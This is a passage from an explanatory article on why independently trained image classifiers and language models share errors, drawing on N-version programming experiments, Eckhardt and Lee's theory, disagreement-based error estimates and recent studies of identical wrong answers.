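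The winner, Analysis by Synthesis, is a generative classifier. It has a separate variational autoencoder for each digit and chooses the digit whose autoencoder gives the image the highest likelihood. Most of the other models were discriminative, meaning they were trained only to map images to labels. When two discriminative models disagreed, the image often looked meaningless to people, which counted against both models. One discriminative network still classified such images as digits after it was also trained on non-digit images.

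The second experiment used seven models for CIFAR-10 photographs, with 420 controversial and 60 ordinary images. Golan and colleagues ran it twice, each time with 30 people and a new batch of controversial images. The best model was JEM-20, which combines discriminative and generative training. It has the same architecture as one of the purely discriminative networks it beat, so architecture alone does not explain its lead.

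No model predicted a person's ratings as well as the average ratings of the other participants did. The best model also depended on the kind of image. On ordinary digits, the discriminative models matched people better than Analysis by Synthesis did, and on ordinary photographs the discriminative network VGG-16 matched them best. On the controversial photographs alone, JEM-20 was not significantly better than two networks trained to resist adversarial examples. The experiments therefore mainly show how networks behave far from their training data. Starting the search from noise makes such images more likely, although Analysis by Synthesis kept its advantage when the search started from real digits. Golan and colleagues also tested only one trained copy of each model, so some differences could come from the training run rather than the type of model.

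### The maximum discrepancy competition

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *I Am Going MAD*, searched existing photographs for ones on which classifiers disagree. They collected 168,000 unlabelled images from Flickr for 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and ran eleven ImageNet classifiers on every image. For each of the 55 pairs of classifiers, they selected the 30 images on which the two answers differed most.

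The difference between the classifiers' answers was measured with WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy. The distance between two classes is the total weight of the links on the shortest path between them, and links between general categories weigh more than links between specific ones. A drake and an American coot, both water birds, are 0.0037 apart, while a fountain and a church are 0.0859 apart. The selection therefore favours images on which at least one classifier has made a gross mistake over images on which the classifiers choose similar classes, such as two water birds.

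Both classifiers also had to give their answers a confidence of at least 0.8. This threshold was meant to remove images near a decision boundary, and images of things outside ImageNet's classes unless the classifiers confidently mistook them for something else. Five graduate students then judged the 1,650 selected images, less than 1% of the collection. For each classifier separately, they said whether the image contained the object it had named, rather than choosing among 1,000 classes.

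Exactly one classifier was right on 53.5% of the images, and both were wrong on 13.6%. Both were right on the remaining 32.9%, because a photograph may contain several objects, such as guacamole and a mortar. These disagreements involved no error, even though the answers were far apart and both classifiers were confident.

Wang and colleagues ranked the classifiers by comparing their accuracies on the images selected for each pair. EfficientNet-B7 came first, followed by WSL-ResNeXt101, which had the highest ordinary accuracy. The ranking broadly matched the one by ImageNet accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, but there were some notable changes:

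| Classifier | ImageNet accuracy | Rank by accuracy | Rank in the competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSL-ResNeXt101 | 85.44% | 1 | 2 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.48% | 2 | 1 |
| PNASNet-5-Large | 82.74% | 3 | 7 |
| ResNet101 | 77.37% | 9 | 10 |
| VGG16BN | 73.36% | 10 | 9 |
| ResNet34 | 73.31% | 11 | 11 |

VGG16BN and ResNet34 are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but the competition separated them and placed VGG16BN above the more accurate ResNet101. The ranking was fairly stable once each pair of classifiers had more than 15 images, but it reflects performance on specially selected images. Wang and colleagues state that the competition cannot measure a classifier's absolute performance and should complement ordinary accuracy tests.

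Some classifiers also seemed to rely on accidental features of the images. They confidently reported a snorkel in an underwater scene, a basketball on a court or a toaster near toasted bread when no such object was visible. WSL-ResNeXt101 tended to name objects in the foreground and EfficientNet-B7 those in the background. These observations come from looking at examples. Editing the images, for instance by replacing the underwater background, would better test what the classifiers rely on.

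### Disagreement as an estimate of error

A tester can learn something about models' accuracy from how often they disagree on ordinary inputs. If two networks have the same error rate *e*, their disagreement rate can be anywhere from 0 to 2*e*. In 2020, Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal trained pairs of networks on separate datasets and found that the disagreement rate was close to *e*.

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found nearly the same result for networks trained on the same data. They trained ResNet18 networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and varied one or more parts of the training procedure. Each row of the table gives averages over 100 networks.

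| What differed between training runs | Test error | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Sharing the training images made the networks agree more, but only slightly. In experiments with other settings and datasets, the test error of such networks was typically between 1 and 1.3 times their disagreement rate. A disagreement rate of 10% would suggest an error rate of 10% to 13%.

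The near equality also means that the networks share many errors. If *b* is the share of inputs on which both networks are wrong, and *s* the share on which they give the same wrong answer, then with equal error rates *d* = *e* requires *b* + *s* = *e*. Since *s* cannot exceed *b*, at least half of each network's errors must be on inputs that the other also gets wrong.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the result to calibration. Training many times with different seeds produces an ensemble of networks, whose confidence in an answer is the share of networks that give it. The ensemble is calibrated if this share matches how often the answer is right. For example, among inputs on which 90% of the networks answer "yes", "yes" should be correct for 90%.

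To prove this for two classes, we assume that "yes" is correct for a share *q* of all the inputs on which a share *q* of runs answers "yes".

- **Disagreement.** Two randomly chosen runs disagree if one answers "yes" and the other "no". This happens with probability *q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q* = 2*q*(1 − *q*).
- **Error.** A randomly chosen run is wrong if the truth is "yes" and it answers "no", or if the truth is "no" and it answers "yes". This happens with probability *q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q* = 2*q*(1 − *q*).

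The true labels behave like the answers of one more training run. If *q* is 0.9, both rates are 18%. The rates are equal for every value of *q*, so they are also equal over all the inputs.

The equality fails if the ensemble is overconfident. Suppose 90% of runs answer "yes" but "yes" is true for only 60% of the inputs. The runs still disagree 18% of the time, because their answers have not changed, but a run is now wrong with probability 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 42%. More generally, if a fraction *q* of runs answer "yes" and "yes" is true with probability *p*, the error rate exceeds the disagreement rate by (*q* − *p*)(2*q* − 1), which here is 0.3 × 0.8 = 24 percentage points.

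Jiang and colleagues prove that, with more than two classes, the average error and disagreement rates differ by at most a measure of miscalibration across all the classes. This limit is loose. For the networks with different starting weights, the gap was 3.0 percentage points and the limit was 9.8. The proof also concerns averages over many runs, so their theory does not fully explain why a single pair usually gives a good estimate, which Jiang and colleagues found surprising.

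The networks should also come from the same training procedure. The first pair of MNIST classifiers in the DiffGAN experiments, which had different architectures, disagreed on 82 of 10,000 test images but averaged only 62 errors, so the disagreement rate would have overestimated their mean error by about a third.

### Unfamiliar data and searched inputs

Estimating error without labels would be most useful when a model is applied to a new kind of data, but calibration is also least certain then. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one style of picture and tested them on others, using photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, the disagreement rate stayed close to the error rate except when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, and when networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs.

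Kirsch and Gal object that the explanation is circular. To know that disagreement equals error on new data, a tester has to check that the ensemble is calibrated on those data, which requires labels. With the labels, the tester could measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the problem, though they think it may be safe to assume calibration when the new data resemble the training data. Kirsch and Gal also argue that the theorem adds little, because the average disagreement rate is just the error rate that the ensemble's confidences predict.

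To test whether calibration holds steady, they then trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds images of the same classes from ImageNet. Calibration worsened as they included inputs with more disagreement, even on CIFAR-10, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. Yet the gap between error and disagreement levelled off, and error rose almost linearly with disagreement. Disagreement can therefore track error even where calibration is poor, but the theorem does not explain why, so testers cannot use it to decide when to rely on disagreement in such cases.

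When the accuracy of many networks on new data is plotted against their accuracy on familiar data, the points often follow a straight line. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that, in such cases, agreement between pairs of networks follows nearly the same line. A tester can find the agreement line without labelling the new data, then use it to estimate a network's accuracy on that data from its known accuracy on familiar data. This method assumes that the two lines match instead of assuming calibration, but again only labels can confirm the assumption for a particular dataset.

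All these results concern samples of images that were not selected for disagreement, so the number of triggering inputs that a search finds cannot be read as an error rate in the same way. A search favours the inputs on which models disagree most, and Kirsch and Gal found that calibration is worst on those inputs. To estimate an error rate from disagreement, a tester needs a random sample of the inputs that the model will receive in use.

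## Why do independently trained models make the same mistakes?

Comparing models cannot expose an error when they all give the same wrong answer. Pei and colleagues list this among DeepXplore's limitations but say it was not a significant issue in practice. They argue that developers mostly build and train their networks independently, so "the odds of all of them making the same mistake is low". They did not measure those odds, and could not have done so with DeepXplore, because it saves only the inputs on which the networks differ.

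The networks in their experiments were also less independent than this suggests. The three LeNets were trained on the same 60,000 digits, VGG-16 and VGG-19 share a design but have different numbers of layers, and all three driving networks were variants of DAVE-2. The three PDF malware detectors were trained on the same 17,205 documents, used the same 135 features, and differed only in having two, three or four hidden layers. If a malicious document and a harmless one have the same 135 values, each detector must classify them the same way.

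Software engineers once relied on a similar assumption about separately written programs. Researchers tested it in the 1980s, and it failed.

### An experiment with 27 programs

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the output that most of them give. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently, meaning that one version's failure doesn't make another's more likely. If two versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail on only one input in a million.

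Some engineers also proposed relying on this in testing, by running two versions on many inputs and accepting every output on which the versions agreed. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, pointed out that two earlier experiments had judged their programs this way and could therefore have missed errors that the versions shared.

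To test the assumption, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

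The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But more than one version failed on 1,255 tests, whereas independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 127 such tests. On two tests, eight versions failed together. One version from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one from California failed on all of those and 613 others. If their failures had been independent, the two versions would probably never have failed on the same test.

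Some of the students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points on a straight line can form an angle. This fault made one version fail 231 times and another only 37 times, because the surrounding code differed. Whenever the second version failed, the first did too.

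Different mistakes could also cause failures on the same input. Knight and Leveson wrote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that many of the faults behind the coincident failures seemed unrelated, and that some were in quite different parts of the programs. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) gives a model of how this happens.

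The critics were Algirdas Avizienis, a proponent of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and three of his former students. They argued that the versions came from a casual classroom process with too little testing, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own six-program experiment, in which they had found few identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their versions had failed less often than those in the critics' earlier experiments. They added that the six-program experiment had not tested independence, since counting identical faults does not show how often programs fail together. One of the critics, John Kelly, had taken part in a NASA-led project that did test independence, using 20 programs from four universities. The researchers on that project also rejected independence.

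Another critic, Mark Joseph, argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only when versions make similar errors at the same time. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no result has also failed. That is true of an aircraft's controls, but a tester can find errors by comparing two versions that fail in different ways. Knight and Leveson counted a failure if a program crashed or got any of 241 true-or-false results wrong, so some of their coincident failures would have shown up as disagreements. Their experiment shows that the programs had many coincident failures, but not how many of these involved identical errors.

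They limited their conclusion to the one program they had tested. More evidence may follow, because language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with many versions again.

### Why isolation does not produce independence

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained mathematically why programs written in isolation fail together. Imagine everyone who might write the program, and let θ(*x*) (theta) be the share of them whose version would fail on input *x*. An input with a high θ is a hard one. The chance that two versions both fail follows in three steps:

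1. Take one input *x* and choose two versions at random. The choices do not affect each other, so both versions fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*) · θ(*x*) = θ(*x*)².
2. Average over all inputs, giving each a weight according to how often it occurs in use. If E stands for this average, one version fails with probability E[θ], and two versions both fail with probability E[θ²].
3. The variance of θ measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. By definition, Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])².

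Rearranging the last equation gives:

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If failures were independent, the right side would have only its first term. The variance is positive unless all inputs are equally hard, so on average two versions fail together more often than independence predicts, even if their developers never communicate. A particular pair can still fail on entirely different inputs.

Small differences in difficulty between inputs only slightly increase how often models fail together. Eckhardt and Lee give the example of two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, both coins land tails 26% of the time, compared with 25% for two independent fair coins.

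The effect is much larger when a few inputs cause most of the failures. Suppose each version fails on 1% of inputs on average. In one case, θ is 0.01 for every input. In the other, θ is 0.5 for 2% of the inputs and 0 for the rest. The last row of the table assumes a task with two classes, where two wrong answers must be identical.

| | Every input equally hard | Only 2% of inputs hard |
|---|---|---|
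| One given version is wrong | 1% | 1% |
| Both versions are wrong | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| At least one version is wrong | 1.99% | 1.5% |
| Share of the inputs in the row above that a comparison misses | 0.5% | 33% |

The two versions fail together 50 times as often in the second case, although each is as accurate as before. If one version fails, the other has a 50% chance of failing too, instead of 1%.

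Adding versions to a vote also helps less than it would if the versions failed independently. For one distribution of difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee thought reasonable, a majority vote needed 17 versions to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would have been enough with independent failures. Where θ is above 0.5, most versions are wrong, so adding versions makes the vote more likely to give the wrong result.

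Extra versions are more useful to a tester who looks for any disagreement. In the second case in the table, two versions are both wrong on 25% of the hard inputs, three are all wrong on 12.5%, and five are all wrong on about 3%. But if θ is 1 for some input, every version is wrong on it, and in a task with two classes they all give the same wrong answer, so adding versions can't reveal the error.

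### Using deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that all the versions come from the same population of programmers. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to versions developed by different methods. Let θ_A(*x*) be the chance that a version developed by method A fails on *x*, and θ_B(*x*) the chance for method B. The same reasoning then gives the probability that both versions fail:

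E[θ_A · θ_B] = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, versions developed by different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose method A fails half the time on 2% of inputs, and method B fails half the time on a separate 2%. Each version is wrong on 1% of inputs, so if failures were independent, both versions would fail together on 0.01% (0.0001) of inputs. Here they never fail together, because no input is hard for both methods. The covariance is −0.0001, which exactly cancels the 0.0001 expected under independence. Comparing the two versions therefore reveals every error either one makes.

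This advantage disappears quickly if the hard inputs overlap. If half of method A's hard inputs are also hard for B, both versions fail together on 0.25% of inputs, 25 times the rate if they failed independently. In this example, the two methods do better than independence only if they share fewer than one in 50 of their hard inputs.

Software managers can let teams choose their methods and hope for natural variation, or they can require different methods, such as different programming languages. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that differences in how people work lead only indirectly to differences in when their programs fail. They also describe functional diversity, in which subsystems use different inputs and physical principles. For example, an aircraft may have instruments that estimate its altitude in different ways, so a condition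 that causes an error in one may not affect the others.

### What makes an input hard for every network

These models apply to networks if training runs take the place of programmers. θ(*x*) is then the fraction of one training procedure's runs that produce a network that is wrong on *x*. Networks that differ only in their random seeds come from the same procedure, so the variance formula applies. If they differ in architecture or data, each procedure has its own θ, and the covariance formula applies.

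Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, found signs that architecture affects which inputs are hard. They trained several kinds of model on the same 2,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and measured how strongly their errors correlated on 500 others. The errors of two convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image, correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of the other models. Li and colleagues did not try to make the models accurate, so the pattern may differ for well-trained ones.

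Some inputs are hard because they lack the information needed for a correct answer. Li and colleagues had several kinds of model predict house prices in Californian districts, and the errors of every pair were positively correlated. If houses in a district cost more than the recorded features suggest, every model that uses those features will tend to guess too low. Eight models that each lacked a different feature still made moderately to strongly correlated errors. Shrinking every photograph before training can also cause shared errors by removing the detail that distinguishes two classes.

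Networks can also share gaps in their training data. If a public collection of road scenes contains no snow, networks trained on it may all mistake a snow-covered kerb for open road. Collecting separate data helps only if the new collection includes what the first one lacks. If two companies each film their own roads in summer, their images will differ, but neither set will show snowy roads.

Networks can also learn errors in the labels, especially systematic ones. Correct labels on similar images can outweigh a few random mistakes, but if annotators consistently label coots as ducks, the networks learn the mistake. A second dataset will repeat it if its annotators follow the same instructions, and the wrong answers will count as correct on a test set with the same labels. Comparing two networks trained on the same mislabelled data would not reveal the mistake, so DeepXplore's search for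 mislabelled 9s needed one network trained on clean labels.

Networks with different architectures may learn the same shortcut. For example, ink marks around suspicious skin lesions are a good predictor of cancer for any network that can detect them. Networks that use the marks will tend to miss the same unmarked cancers and mistake the same marked harmless spots for cancer.

Many developers now start from the same foundation model, a large network already trained on broad data, and fine-tune it (train it further) for their own task. Li and colleagues warn that the fine-tuned models will probably inherit its defects. In some cases this follows directly from how they fine-tune. For image classification, they leave the original network unchanged and train a small layer on top of its outputs. If the original network produces the same outputs for two images, no layer on top can distinguish them,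 whatever data it learns from.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned eight language models to classify the sentiment of financial news. The models' errors were more widely correlated than those of the image classifiers. Li and colleagues attribute this to the language models' similar architecture, the transformer. But the image experiment covered a wider range of model types, including some that are not neural networks. The language models had also probably learnt from some of the same text before fine-tuning, so the experiment does not show how much of the correlation comes from the architecture.

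Models copy errors most directly through distillation, in which developers train one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Where the teacher is wrong, training pushes the student towards the same wrong answer. Comparing the two mainly reveals where the student failed to copy the teacher, and in those cases the student may be right. Two students of the same teacher can share its errors even if they have different architectures.

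### Adversarial examples that fool several networks

Adversarial examples provide evidence that networks rely on some of the same features. An image altered to fool one network often fools others too, including networks with different architectures. The attacker uses only the first network's gradients to choose the alteration. If the networks had learnt unrelated features, the alteration should affect the second network little more than random noise of the same size. When the effect is much larger, both networks must be sensitive to some of the same patterns in the image, even if people cannot see them.

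When an alteration transfers, the networks may still assign the input to different wrong classes. The alterations are also artificial, so how often they transfer does not determine how often the networks share errors on ordinary inputs. But transfer makes disagreements harder to find, because a change that lowers one network's confidence can easily lower the others' too.

### Differences between programmers and networks

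The comparison with programmers suggests why networks share errors, but not how many. The students' common mistakes came from gaps in their knowledge of geometry and numerical methods, and Knight and Leveson had carefully corrected the specification beforehand. A network's only specification is its training data, which may be wrong. Networks trained on the same faulty data can therefore all make the same errors, much as programs written from the same faulty specification can.

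Two students bring different education and experience to the task, while two runs of the same training procedure may differ only in their random numbers. This could make networks more alike than the students' programs. On the other hand, two networks can make different mistakes on the same input when there are 1,000 classes to choose from. Each of the students' results was either true or false, so two programs that both got a result wrong had to give the same wrong answer.

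Eckhardt and Lee's formula, like estimates of error from disagreement, applies to inputs as they occur in use, so a tester cannot apply it directly to triggering inputs selected by a search.

θ is easier to estimate for neural networks than for software. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the model as essentially conceptual because θ is hard to estimate for software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability such software requires. Image classifiers fail far more often, and retraining a small one takes little compute, so a tester can train 100 networks with different seeds and count how many misclassify each labelled image. If 60 of them misclassify an image, its estimated θ for that training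 procedure is 0.6. Repeating this with another architecture or dataset shows whether the same images remain hard.

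## How often do models fail together?

Around 2020, researchers used labelled test sets to count how often two image classifiers were wrong on the same input, and they have since done the same for language models. In both cases, models share far more errors than they would if their errors were independent. The image studies mostly recorded only whether each answer was right, so they don't show how often two models gave the same wrong answer, which differential testing would miss. Several studies of language models counted these identical errors.

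### Shared errors in the DiffGAN experiments

For each of their eight pairs of classifiers, Aghababaeyan and colleagues reported how many errors each classifier made and how many ordinary test images the two disagreed on, but not how many errors they shared. If errors and disagreements were counted on the same 10,000 images, these figures limit how many errors the two classifiers can share.

The formula for the disagreement rate implies that the first MNIST pair shares between 21 and 42 errors. If their errors were independent, the two classifiers would share 0.37 errors on average (10,000 × 0.0074 × 0.0050).

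For the second CIFAR-10 pair, the number of images that both classifiers get wrong (*b*) plus the number to which they give the same wrong answer (*s*) is 698 + 673 − 618 = 753. Because *s* cannot exceed *b*, the classifiers share at least 377 errors, compared with the 47 expected if their errors were independent. The better classifier makes only 673 errors, so at least 753 − 673 = 80 of the shared errors are identical.

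| Pair | Errors | Disagreements | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, architecture | 74 and 50 | 82 | 21 to 42 | 0.37 | 0 to 21 |
| MNIST, training images | 91 and 45 | 95 | 21 to 41 | 0.41 | 0 to 20 |
| MNIST, optimiser | 296 and 107 | 268 | 68 to 107 | 3.2 | 28 to 67 |
| MNIST, settings | 115 and 67 | 112 | 35 to 67 | 0.77 | 3 to 35 |
| CIFAR-10, architecture | 1,662 and 1,429 | 1,993 | 549 to 1,098 | 237 | 0 to 549 |
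| CIFAR-10, training images | 698 and 673 | 618 | 377 to 673 | 47 | 80 to 376 |
| CIFAR-10, optimiser | 1,090 and 722 | 959 | 427 to 722 | 79 | 131 to 426 |
| CIFAR-10, settings | 1,915 and 1,662 | 1,750 | 914 to 1,662 | 318 | 165 to 913 |

The two classifiers in the second CIFAR-10 pair had the same architecture and differed only in how far the experimenters had shifted, zoomed and rotated 20,000 of the training images. At least one of them was wrong on between 698 and 994 images. Comparing their answers misses 11% to 38% of these, because both gave the same wrong answer.

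The first MNIST pair shares at least 57 times as many errors as independence predicts, and the first CIFAR-10 pair at least 2.3 times as many. A fair comparison between pairs has to account for their error rates, which limit how large this ratio can be. The better classifier in the CIFAR-10 pair makes 1,429 errors, so the pair could share at most six times the 237 that independence predicts. The higher MNIST ratio therefore does not mean that the MNIST networks are more alike.

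### Image classifiers from 2019 to 2021

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared all 2,145 pairs of 66 ImageNet classifiers, measuring the share of images on which both classifiers in a pair were right or both were wrong. This share averaged 0.85, compared with the 0.62 expected if their errors were independent. The classifiers' average accuracy was 75.6%. Two classifiers with exactly that accuracy and a share of 0.85 would both be wrong on 16.9% of the images, compared with 6.0% if their errors were independent.

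Mania and colleagues wanted to explain why researchers could reuse the same test images for years without getting misleading results. If each new model mostly repeats the right and wrong answers of earlier ones, testing many models gives few extra chances to score well by luck. This similarity is a drawback for differential testing, which misses an error when all the models give the same wrong answer.

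To correct for accuracy, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to measure agreement between people. If two models have accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *o* is the share of inputs on which both are right or both are wrong, then:

- expected share: *c* = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)
- error consistency: κ = (*o* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

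A κ of 0 means that the errors overlap as much as independent errors would, and a κ of 1 means that the models are wrong on exactly the same inputs. If two models make 300 and 250 errors on 10,000 inputs and share 150 of those errors, *o* is 97.5% and *c* is 94.65%, so κ is 0.53. In the DiffGAN experiments on CIFAR-10 classifiers, κ lies between 0.24 and 0.66 for the pair with different architectures, and between 0.52 and 0.98 for the pair with different training images.

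Geirhos and colleagues asked people and 16 convolutional networks to sort images into 16 categories such as "car" and "dog". Besides ordinary photographs, they used silhouettes, line drawings, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. On all three kinds of unusual image, the networks' errors were more consistent with one another than people's were. The most consistent pair (κ = 0.793) had different designs, one with 121 layers and the other with 18. Networks of similar design were more consistent on average, but consistency was high throughout. All the networks had been trained on ImageNet, so using different architectures did little to offset the shared training data.

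On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, κ averaged 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. Between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, it was 0.711. So, at least on images like these, a person is a much more independent check on a network than another network is.

Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, studied which differences in training make errors overlap less. They compared a ResNet-50 with models of similar accuracy, between 74% and 78% on ImageNet, that differed from it in one of these ways:

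1. the random starting weights
2. training settings, such as the learning rate
3. the architecture
4. the training objective, meaning what training rewards the network for
5. the dataset

They measured the share of images that exactly one of the two models classified correctly, and it increased at each step in this order. The two models always disagree on such an image. If each model has error rate *e* and both misclassify a fraction *b* of the images, this share equals 2(*e* − *b*), so for a given *e*, a higher share means the models have fewer errors in common.

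The models trained on other datasets included CLIP and ALIGN, which learnt to match pictures with text instead of assigning them to fixed classes. One version of CLIP did better than the ResNet-50 on human-made objects but worse on nature. The models that differed most usually had both a different objective and a different dataset, so the study does not show how much each contributed. Only two models differed in the objective alone.

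### Identical wrong answers from language models

Multiple-choice tests make identical errors easy to count. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 71 language models on Helm and 349 on a HuggingFace leaderboard, two public rankings of models. Each of Helm's 14,042 questions has one right option and three wrong ones, so two models that each picked a wrong option at random would agree a third of the time. When both models were wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average.

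Most of the 12,032 HuggingFace questions have ten options, so chance would produce 12.7% agreement between wrong answers. Average agreement was 42.3%, and every pair exceeded chance. These figures are *s*/*b*, the share of shared errors that are identical. For an average pair on Helm, comparing answers would therefore expose only 40% of the questions that both models get wrong.

Kim and colleagues then used regression to find which properties of a pair of models predicted this agreement. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on HuggingFace. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, the regression predicts 60.2% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 73.7% if both are one standard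 deviation more accurate.

Some pairs were almost identical. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A tester who chooses models from different companies may still be comparing near-copies.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. They used a different measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). Like κ, CAPA corrects for accuracy, but it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities that the models give to all the options, not just their final choices. If this trend continues, comparing models will miss a growing share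 of their errors, even as the total number of errors falls.

Newer models also fail together on specialised questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option questions. They report that the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. They don't give the level expected by chance, which depends on how they calculated the figure. If 87% is the probability that two failing models chose the same option, the chance level is a third. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, two failing models that guessed at random would average 67%.

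A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help. But the vote did much better than the models' average of 74.6%, and a tester without labels may not know which model is best. Still, if 15 models of average accuracy had made independent errors, a majority would have been right on about 98% of the questions.

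At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. All 15 failed on the other five, so comparing their answers would miss errors on at most those five. All the models are more likely to make the same error when there are fewer of them and only two possible answers. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four language models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about features of writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 (5.7%).

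### Chance levels for wrong answers

The chance level of a third assumes that each wrong option is equally likely, but some models choose certain positions in the list more often than others. Suppose the correct answer is D, and two models both choose A for 70% of their wrong answers and B and C for 15% each. Their wrong answers will coincide 53.5% of the time (0.49 + 0.0225 + 0.0225), even if the content of the question has no effect on either model's choice.

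*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses each model's own wrong answers to calculate how often two models would choose the same wrong answer by chance. It shuffles one model's wrong answers among the questions, keeping the number of times the model chose each option, and counts how many still match the other model's. The paper compared GPT-4.1 and three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models were wrong on six of these, and some of the agreement appeared to exceed chance. But the sample was small, and one comparison with only 12 shared errors was not statistically significant.

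*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) tested whether some groups of questions tend to be answered correctly or incorrectly together across 24 models. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern came from preferences for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letters instead of the questions. The pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so letter preferences may matter much less for stronger models. Ali did not measure how often two models choose the same wrong option on a question.

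Models may also give the same wrong answer because it looks right and the other wrong options are obviously wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this using a measure called correlated wrong-answer agreement, which is the number of identical errors divided by the number of cases in which at least one model is wrong. If at least one of two models is wrong on 400 inputs, and they give the same wrong answer on 100 of them, the agreement is 25%. Comparing the two models' answers would therefore miss 25% of these inputs.

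The expected value of this measure depends on the two models' error rates and on how often other models give the same wrong answers to the same questions. A pair that scores above the expected value is more alike than can be explained by the tendency of all models to choose certain wrong answers. This helps explain why the two models agree, but it doesn't make a comparison more reliable.

### Forecasts and numerical estimates

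When models output numbers instead of choosing options, researchers often measure how the models' errors correlate. Both models' errors are calculated by comparison with the same correct value, so the errors can correlate even if the models have nothing in common.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. The models might have learnt some outcomes in training, so Spiro also removed questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The correlation on the remaining 414 questions was 0.78.

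The chance level for these correlations is above zero, because the same outcome enters both forecasters' errors. Suppose two forecasters choose probabilities at random, independently of each other and of the outcomes, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If half the outcomes are "yes", the outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the forecasts a variance of 0.04. The correlation between the two forecasters' errors is then 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86, which is higher than Spiro's figure.

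Spiro compares the correlation of 0.77 with the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among human forecasters. The people answered different questions, which makes the comparison less informative. All three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common bias.

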